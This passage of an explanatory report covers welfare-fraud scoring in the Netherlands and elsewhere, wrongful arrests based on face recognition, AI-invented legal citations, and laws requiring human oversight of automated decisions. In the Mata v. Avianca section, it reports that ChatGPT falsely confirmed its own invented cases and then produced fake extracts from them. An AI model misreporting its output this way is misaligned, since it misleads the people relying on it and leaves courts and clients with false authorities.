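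Meanwhile, the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two MPs and reporters at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw kept drawing attention to the matter. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), which concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed ministers and officials, but also parliament for passing such a harsh law and judges for upholding it. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, although Rutte led the next government.

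A second inquiry looked at Dutch policy on benefit fraud since the 1990s. In its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* (Blind to People and the Law), it again faulted all three branches of the state and warned that another such scandal could happen. The longer history suggests that the model was a late addition, since politicians had been toughening penalties for claimants long before anyone trained it.

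### Compensation at the end of 2026

Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents. About 69,000 people applied, and the government recognised more than 43,000 as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement from February, reports that every recognised parent had been fully assessed and would receive at least €30,000. About 7,400 had objected to the result.

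Parents who lost a job or a house can claim more, but these claims are processed slowly. By March about 19,000 parents had applied and 3,300 had been paid, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Around 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to switch to faster schemes. One of these, run by a foundation, was settling about 300 cases a month in September but needed to settle at least 675 to meet the target of making every offer by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that Palmen planned a task force to speed it up. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) explains that in October the cabinet also sent parliament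 a bill to clarify deadlines and the help municipalities must give.

The number of victims is in dispute. In June the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays the story and adds that senior officials had ignored internal warnings and that the ministry would not ask for the money back. If NRC's sources are right, almost half of those recognised did not qualify. A generous scheme spares real victims a fight over old records, as Britain's mass quashing of Horizon convictions did, but NRC found that the extra cases had also delayed help for them.

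On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of an affected mother for their own harm. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* reports the court's reasoning that the benefit rules protect parents and not their children, but that the state must consider a child's interests in its decisions and could have foreseen that mounting demands would hurt the whole family. The court called the case exceptional because the demands covered eight years and came to more than €200,000, so other children cannot simply rely on the ruling. A week later, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), MPs from three parties, raised it with the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

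### Why a court struck down SyRI

The childcare model used applications to one agency, while SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) was meant to find fraud by linking records from many agencies. A 2014 law let municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and inspectors pool up to 17 categories of data, including work, housing, debts and benefits. A government data bureau replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model. It then restored the names of the people the model had flagged, and the labour inspectorate examined their cases further before issuing a risk report. A report meant that a person deserved investigation, but it did not impose a penalty.

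Civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers challenged the law. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

The court accepted that preventing benefit fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But Article 8 also requires a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion on individuals. The state would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It did not routinely tell people that it had analysed their data, or that they were the subject of a risk report. The judges could not check how the system worked either, so they could not assess whether the intrusion was justified.

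They also saw a danger of discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so it could find fraud only among the people who lived there. The court found that the law contained too few safeguards for anyone to rule out discrimination, but it did not find that SyRI's use in these neighbourhoods had led to it.

The state did not appeal. As in Houston, a secret method failed in court even though nobody had shown that any particular score was wrong. The judgment left room for a fraud model that outsiders could inspect. In July 2024, however, Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed" in how public agencies use algorithms.

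### Rotterdam's score

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. It suspended the model after the city's court of audit criticised it. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, then obtained the code and the trained model from the city, and published its analysis with the magazine WIRED in March 2023.

The consultancy Accenture had built the first version. The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, children, past relationships, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions. Developers had trained it on 12,707 earlier investigations. It combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about a person, so the effect of one answer could depend on many others.

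The reporters had the model, so they could test it in a way that Glenn Rodríguez could not test his COMPAS score. They changed one fact about an invented person, ran the model again and saw how the score changed. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could each raise it. Some inputs also lost their meaning when they were entered into the model. A caseworker's written comment could count only as the presence of a comment, whether it was praise or criticism.

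The reporters found that the model was only modestly better than choosing people at random. A ranking like that can still be worth using to save a city some work if investigations do little harm to innocent people. In Rotterdam, an investigation could mean home visits and questions about bank statements and private life, so the city did real harm to the people it wrongly selected, for a small gain in accuracy. The city deserves some credit for sharing its model, because the reporters had asked many authorities for theirs and few gave them anything comparable.

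### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw reported on the project in June 2025. The city's model, Smart Check, was meant to screen new welfare applications and send suspicious ones to an investigator. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its developers chose a type of model that let staff see how much each characteristic added to the score. They consulted outside experts and a council of welfare clients, which opposed the project.

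The developers trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. In the first tests it wrongly flagged applicants with a foreign nationality more often than Dutch ones, even though it had no data on their nationality. Other facts about an applicant can indicate nationality, and past investigations may have reflected caseworkers' own suspicions. The developers then gave some training cases more weight and others less, which largely removed the difference.

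In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on about 1,600 real applications. It was again biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city's head of social affairs, ended the project, which had cost about €500,000.

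The pilot shows why a correction made on old data may not last. Reweighting balances the errors among people in the training set, but new applicants may differ from them, and in a small pilot a few dozen cases can shift the error rates. The city also had to choose which errors to balance, which the COMPAS dispute had shown to be unavoidable. The disappointing accuracy would have been reason enough to stop even if the errors had fallen evenly on every group.

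Dropping the model returned the choice to caseworkers, who may also be biased. Their biases are harder to measure, because a caseworker given the same file twice, with only the applicant's sex changed, might remember it. Amsterdam could compare the model with its caseworkers because it ran a pilot before relying on the software, whereas the tax authority had used its citizenship indicator for about five years before removing it.

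### Sweden, Denmark and France

In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet examined a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to check parents who claimed benefit while caring for a sick child. They found that it disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes. The agency had refused to explain the model in detail, and the reporters relied on older data that an inspectorate had collected.

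The same month, Amnesty published a report on Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish welfare authority. The report warned that the authority's fraud-detection tools might discriminate against disabled people, migrants and people on low incomes, and called for a halt to the system, according to Digital Watch's *Amnesty International raises alarm over AI-driven discrimination in Danish welfare system*. This warning is weaker evidence than that from Rotterdam, where outsiders could measure the effect of each input to the model.

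The largest of these systems is in France, where the family benefits agency gives a risk score to households containing more than 30 million people. A low income, unemployment or an address in a poor district can raise the score. Some of this is to be expected in a model that looks for overpayments, because income-tested benefits change with a claimant's earnings, and each change is another chance for a mistake. As a result, poorer families face more checks because their benefits are more complicated. In October 2024 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, Amnesty and 13 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring, arguing that it breaches data-protection law and discriminates against the people it selects.

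## Face recognition and text-generating AI in policing and the courts, 2020 to 2026

Police face-recognition software also ranks people for officials to look into, but from a much larger group than the Dutch and French fraud models did. Those models scored people who had dealings with a benefits agency, whereas a face-recognition search can rank millions of people with no connection to the crime. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a search placed an old photograph of him ninth in a list of 243. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest of this kind, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. (The ACLU, or American Civil Liberties Union, represented him.)

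### How a search ranks faces

A phone that unlocks by face compares its user with one stored picture. Police usually attempt a harder task, comparing a face in a crime-scene picture (the probe image) with every picture in a database. King (2023) explains the steps in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*. He is an engineer who managed face-recognition research for American intelligence agencies, and Williams's lawyers paid him for the report.

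1. The software finds the face in the probe image, then resizes and enhances it.
2. It converts the face into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
3. It compares this template with the template of every picture in the database and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. It lists the pictures with the highest scores, starting with the most similar.

An agency can set the software to hide candidates below a certain score, or to return a fixed number of candidates however low their scores. Michigan's system appears to have worked the second way.

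A similarity score measures how closely two pictures match according to a particular program, not the probability that they show the same person. The first candidate is only the person in the database whose picture scored highest against the probe image. If the culprit's picture is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and a system that always returns 243 names will return the names of 243 innocent people.

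A large database makes lookalikes more likely. Michigan's database held about 49 million pictures. If a program gave a misleadingly high score to one in a million pairs of pictures of different people, a single search of that database would produce about 49 false matches. The culprit's own picture may score lower than some of them if the probe image is dark or blurred.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency that tests these programs, has reported accuracy as high as 99.99% for the best ones under ideal conditions, with a database of 12 million mugshots. King warns that poor images can produce much less accurate results.

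### From a blurred picture to an arrest

On 2 October 2018 a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The following March, Detroit police sent three stills from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, where an analyst chose one to search with. She rated the image "poor". King estimated that the face in it measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Software suppliers had told him that false matches became significantly more likely when there were fewer than 35 pixels between the eyes, even with good lighting and a face turned to the camera.

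The state's system used two face-recognition programs, each of which returned 243 candidates. Williams's expired driving licence was ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. A newer licence picture of him was also in the database, but neither program listed it. A separate search of an FBI database returned nobody. King thought these results should have made the police doubt the match. The newer picture's absence from both lists is the best reason for doubt, since a program that had recognised Williams should probably have found both pictures. The FBI result is harder to interpret because nobody knows why that search failed.

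The analyst picked Williams by eye as the most promising candidate, then compared 13 features of his head and neck with the probe image. She could see only five without obstruction. A supervisor approved her choice four minutes after receiving it, having seen the two pictures but none of the other candidates. The report to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not give police grounds for an arrest.

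In July 2019 Detroit police showed six photographs, including one of Williams, to an employee of the shop's security contractor. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video, and she picked Williams. The detective then applied for an arrest warrant and wrote, "Face recognition came back with a hit." According to the ACLU's case summary, he left out information that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the search and the line-up were.

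He had not checked where Williams was during the theft, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which says Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. Police arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about thirty hours. During the interrogation, an officer put the shop's stills beside the licence picture. Williams said he was not the man in the stills. In *The Computer Got It Wrong*, an NPR report republished by the radio station KUOW, Williams recalled the reply as, "So I guess the computer got it wrong, too." Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

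King concluded that the software had done what the state police had set it up to do: find people who looked somewhat like the suspect. Three people then reviewed the match, but they all compared the same poor picture with the same man's face, and none had any other evidence about who had taken the watches.

### Why the line-up was not independent evidence

A line-up is useful when police already suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his appearance. If they found his fingerprints at the scene, for example, he would look like the culprit only by chance if he were innocent, so a witness who picks him out adds new evidence. But a suspect found by face recognition is in the line-up because he looks like the culprit, so a witness who notices the same resemblance adds very little evidence that he is guilty.

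In *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, her evidence for Williams, Kovera (2023) describes a 2008 experiment by Megreya and Burton. People looked at a live person and ten photographs at the same time. About 67% chose the person's photograph when it was among the ten, and about 38% still chose somebody when it was not.

If those wrong choices were spread evenly over ten innocent people, viewers would choose each of them about 4% of the time and would be about 18 times as likely to choose the right person as any one innocent person. If one of the ten were a lookalike who attracted all the wrong choices, viewers would choose him 38% of the time. They would then be less than twice as likely to choose the right person as the lookalike, so an identification would be much weaker evidence.

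Detroit's line-up had other faults. The employee knew that face recognition had produced a suspect, and she had a still from the video in front of her. She took seven minutes to choose, although accurate witnesses usually decide within seconds. The lead detective, who knew which photograph showed Williams, stayed in the room.

Suggestion alone can have a large effect. Kovera cites an experiment in which students saw a staged act of vandalism and then viewed a line-up without the vandal. When the instructions implied that he was there, 78% of the students picked somebody, compared with 33% when the instructions said he might not be. Better instructions would therefore prevent some mistakes, but even a witness who had seen the thief clearly might pick an innocent man who closely resembled him.

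### Detroit's new rules and the arrests elsewhere

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city agreed to pay him $300,000. The city did not admit liability, but it accepted detailed rules, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) sets out:

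- Police may use face recognition only to investigate homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or the most serious kind of home invasion. A shoplifting case like the one at Shinola would not qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. Their paperwork must describe any faults in the probe image and list the other pictures of the same person in the database, with dates.
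- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than face recognition links the suspect to the crime. The witness must have seen the culprit in person and must not learn that police used face recognition. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect.
- A face-recognition lead and a positive line-up are not enough for an arrest, even together. Police need further independent evidence and the written approval of two commanding officers.

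Detroit also agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since February 2017 in which face recognition had led to an arrest or a warrant. If police had no independent evidence in a case, they had to tell the prosecutor. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

The rule about line-ups addresses the most serious mistake in Williams's case. In its summary of the settlement, the ACLU (2024) explains that combining a face-recognition lead with a photo line-up "essentially creates a rigged lineup". The ACLU of Maryland has asked police in its state for a similar rule, arguing that the usual warnings on face-recognition reports have not prevented wrongful arrests. Williams's case supports this argument, since the detective had a warning in front of him and applied for a warrant anyway.

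Police elsewhere have made the same mistake. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of face recognition. The man in its title is Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers who sued in June 2026. In December 2023, a police investigator from Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, phoned him about an attempt to lure a child. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. Deputies arrested him eight months later.

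Dillon alleges in a lawsuit that police left facts pointing to someone else out of the warrant application. The ACLU of Florida reports that the suspect was a "regular" at the restaurant, and that a search of licence-plate cameras had not found Dillon's car nearby. No court has tested these claims, but police could easily have checked both points before arresting him.

A man named Killinger sued over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, that was based on face recognition. The officer who arrested him testified in January 2026 that it should never have happened. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer admitted such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none. Detroit's requirement that two commanders approve an arrest may work better, because someone other than the arresting officer has to check for corroboration first.

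Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested this way are black, though Dillon is white. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates for different demographic groups often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. King's own research also found more false matches among people with darker skin, though he could not establish that skin tone alone was the cause. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked programs now show very small differences between groups. That should spread the errors more evenly, but a search of millions of pictures will still find lookalikes.

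The figure of 15 is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that police ran a search. It also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has a national count of searches or of the correct arrests that followed. Face recognition has probably helped police find many guilty people, which is a good reason to use it for leads, but a lead alone is not enough for an arrest.

### Court cases that did not exist

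A face-recognition search returns a real person, though possibly the wrong one, whereas a language model can invent a court case. The model generates text by predicting likely continuations, and it has learned from its training text what court cases look like, so it can give an invented case a plausible title, judge and quotation.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, Roberto Mata claimed that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. His lawyers opposed the airline's motion to dismiss with a brief that relied on several decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the airline could not find the decisions, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were. The lawyers then gave the court supposed extracts from the decisions, which ChatGPT had also produced. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had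 stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

Asking the program to confirm its own answer was a particularly weak check, like running the same search on Williams again with Michigan's software. The lawyers could have found independent evidence in a legal database within minutes.

In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with two such cases in a ruling known as *Ayinde*. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man suing Haringey council had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the second, a solicitor had relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist.

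The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, a police investigation. It also decided that guidance alone was not enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make lawyers check their sources. This was sensible, because the mistakes had continued despite the worldwide publicity about Mata's lawyers.

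Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had passed 500 entries by November 2025, and he said new cases had gone from a few a month to a few a day. The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the invented material and a judge or tribunal dealt with it, so the true number of cases must be higher. Part of the growth may have come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

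Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Neals's ruling, in a shareholder lawsuit, included invented quotations. Wingate's ruling, which temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in education, named people who were not parties to the case. In letters to the Senate that October, the judges said that a law student working for Neals had used ChatGPT and a clerk working for Wingate had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

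Lawyers in the two cases spotted the errors quickly because they knew the facts and had a reason to read the rulings closely. Courts are unusually well suited to catching this kind of mistake because each side has an opponent who wants to find it, whereas a safety meeting about a football match does not.

### West Midlands Police and an invented football match

In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had advised against letting them attend. Their evidence cited disorder at other matches, including one between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

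The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a parliamentary committee that his force did not use AI and blamed the error on a web search. In January 2026 he acknowledged that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Later that week Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the home secretary that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for material to justify a ban, and had overstated the danger from Maccabi's fans. He did not find that antisemitism had influenced the decision. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

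Cooke's findings suggest that the invented match was only a small part of the problem. The force also exaggerated, independently of Copilot, what happened when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Automation bias may explain why an officer copied the false match into the evidence, but the force's wish for a ban would help explain why nobody questioned it. Officers might well have checked the match more carefully if Copilot had invented a peaceful one.

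### Britain's plan for AI in evidence disclosure

In July 2026 the British government announced that police in England and Wales would be able to use AI to sort and summarise evidence. This matters most for disclosure to the defence, the duty the Post Office broke in the Horizon cases. Police must list relevant material that the prosecution does not plan to use, and the prosecutor decides which items to hand over.

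The government has good reason to want help with disclosure. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says that the average fraud case contains more than four million documents and that the current guidance dates from 1996. Officers also spent about 532,000 hours in 2022–23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then decided not to pursue.

The detailed plan is in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), which responds to a review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher. The government will change the official code of practice to make clear that technology can help find relevant material, identify items that the defence may be entitled to, and review large numbers of those items. Officers and prosecutors will not have to examine every document themselves. The government will also pilot AI tools that write the summaries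 in the police's lists, and hopes to extend them to all forces in 2027.

PoliceAI, a new national centre, expects to save six million hours of police time a year by 2028, equivalent to 3,000 officers. That estimate covers all of the centre's work, and the government's announcement gives no separate figure for disclosure, so it is hard to judge how much of the saving would come from this plan.

The government promises that AI will be "an aid" and will not replace legal duties or professional judgment. It has agreed to develop rules on human oversight, testing and record-keeping, and to create a forum that includes judges and defence lawyers. It will also test the summary tools under working conditions before expanding their use. It said it was considering recommendations that prosecutors be more open about the disclosure tools they use.

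The plan's critics care most about that last point. Rebecca Smart, a criminal lawyer quoted in Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, warns of a "computer says no" culture in which people treat flawed results as neutral and impossible to challenge. A practitioner's article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, lists what a defence lawyer would need to know, including which model the police used, what instructions they gave it, how they tested it, what a person checked, and whether they kept a record of the process. The article adds that the prosecution may not know how the model works either, because a private company built it.

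These questions are reasonable because an error in disclosure is much harder to catch than an invented court case. A lawyer can expose an invented case by looking up the citation. To find a helpful email that the software marked irrelevant, she would need records that the other side holds, as a subpostmaster did when facing the presumption of reliability. The article gives the example of a fraud investigation in which software searches for words such as "scheme" or "fake" and misses an ordinary-looking message that would help the defendant.

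Officers miss such messages too, and nobody can read four million documents carefully. AI may therefore find more helpful material than the present system, but police will need to measure this. Suppose 200 of four million documents would help the defendant, and the software finds 180 of them. If officers checked 10,000 randomly chosen documents that the software had not selected, they would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one of the missing 20. They would learn more by mixing in documents that lawyers already know to be helpful and counting how many of those the software finds.

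## Keeping a person in charge of the decision: the rules and how well they work

Like most law on automated decisions, the British government's promise that AI will only be "an aid" in disclosure is based on the assumption that people are safer if a person makes the final decision. The main European and British rules differ on what that person must do, and none specifies how many mistakes the person must catch.

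### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

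The word "solely" gave companies an obvious way to avoid the rule. If one company calculates a score and another acts on it, each can deny having made an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument when a woman known as OQ asked about her score after a lender refused her a loan. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

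The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first ruling on Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The European judges also saw that OQ would otherwise get no explanation, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the score worked.

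The judges did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly", so a lender that refused 60% of low-scoring applicants would be a harder case than OQ's. They left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised credit scores, so the ruling did not ban them. Their reasoning might help an Uber driver whose fraud score largely determined a reviewer's decision, although in OQ's case the score and the refusal came from separate companies.

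### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public administration. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
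- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That is stricter than the procedure in Robert Williams's case, where a supervisor approved an analyst's choice after seeing only two pictures. But EU or national law can exempt the police if it considers a second check disproportionate.

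The EU has postponed these duties. The copy of *Article 14* on the AI Act Documents website gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is a modest measure. The students in Skitka's study obeyed fewer wrong instructions after learning about the bias, but they missed just as many events that the computer had failed to report. The article also puts most of the responsibility on the company that supplies the system, although the office that uses it controls the reviewers' workload and targets. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on suppliers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

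It is also unclear how an inspector would check compliance. She could look for a mention of automation bias in the manual, or she could test reviewers in an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes this range of options and notes that experiments take far more resources. Only an experiment would show whether reviewers catch errors, which is what matters to the people the system has scored.

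### Britain's test of "meaningful" involvement

The United Kingdom has loosened its rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR, with full effect from 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now leave most kinds of significant decision to a computer if it tells the person affected, lets her comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

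Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can decide by regulation whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful. A separate provision lets police withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, so a suspect may never learn that a computer made the decision. In those cases, a person must reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable.

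The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, has examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers told the ICO that the tools only aided decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, whom a wrong score would hurt most. In its example, software marks candidates green, amber or red. The manager concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejection of the reds a solely automated decision, even though a manager clicked the button.

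The ICO (2026) consulted on new guidance until 29 May and plans to use it in a statutory code of practice. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected that the guidance covers an "extremely narrow" set of decisions. These rules stop applying if an employer's managers genuinely weigh every application. But a manager who opens each application and only follows the score may not count as meaningfully involved. The Act requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which includes such scores.

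### Oversight as reassurance, and the reviewer who takes the blame

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of software used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. For example, police officers using live face recognition in London judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were.

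Green also argues that a failed safeguard can itself cause harm, because officials can adopt a dubious program on the ground that somebody will check it, then blame that person when it goes wrong. If an agency expects its staff to override a program often, he thinks it should improve the program or stop using it. He makes a similar argument about the Loomis ruling, in which the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without COMPAS. He sees no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway, and if the score may change the sentence, he thinks the court needed a better answer to the score's errors than the judge's discretion.

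Green would keep human review, but would make an agency publish its reasons for using the software and its evidence that the proposed human review works. The agency could use the software only after public review and approval. These requirements are more demanding than Article 14, and meeting them would probably be slow.

He also cites evidence in favor of human review, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some of the judges' overrides that he counts as harmful may also reflect aims other than prediction, as Stevenson and Doleac suggested about Virginia. But good results in one office are not enough evidence for a law that relies on reviewers in general.

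In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes a "moral crumple zone" as a person in charge of an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, even though they barely controlled it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading information and the managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters.

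A benefits officer who approves hundreds of computer findings a day could end up in the same position. She may have the legal power to reject any of them, but no time to look at the file and no evidence beyond what the computer shows her.

### When a reviewer improves on the program

Adding a reviewer can lower accuracy even if she catches most of the program's mistakes. Take a yes-or-no decision. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs the reviewer reverses, and s the share of right outputs she reverses by mistake. Then:

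accuracy with review = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the program is right 90% of the time, and the reviewer reverses 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. In 100 cases she corrects six mistakes and introduces nine, so accuracy falls to 87%. If the same reviewer checks a program that is right only 60% of the time, accuracy rises to 78%.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the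 AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the studies they cite used the same experimental design, with an equally accurate AI, on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the results in the table. It would also mean that when an office buys software because its staff find a task difficult, those staff may struggle to judge when to trust it.

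Many of these experiments used students or online workers, and most tested an older kind of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that could be compared with the AI working alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35).

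The new figures need some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also differed so much that the average cannot predict what will happen in any particular office. But an almost entirely different set of studies produced the same pattern, so it probably isn't limited to early AI.

### Doctors who work with AI

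*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors, which resemble real professional work more closely. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly beat the model alone. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that an average gain in accuracy can come with over-reliance.

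Specialists do not always follow a wrong answer. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists adopted the model's error and became less accurate as a result in only 12 of those 120, or 10%, whereas Skitka's students followed 65% of the wrong instructions they received.

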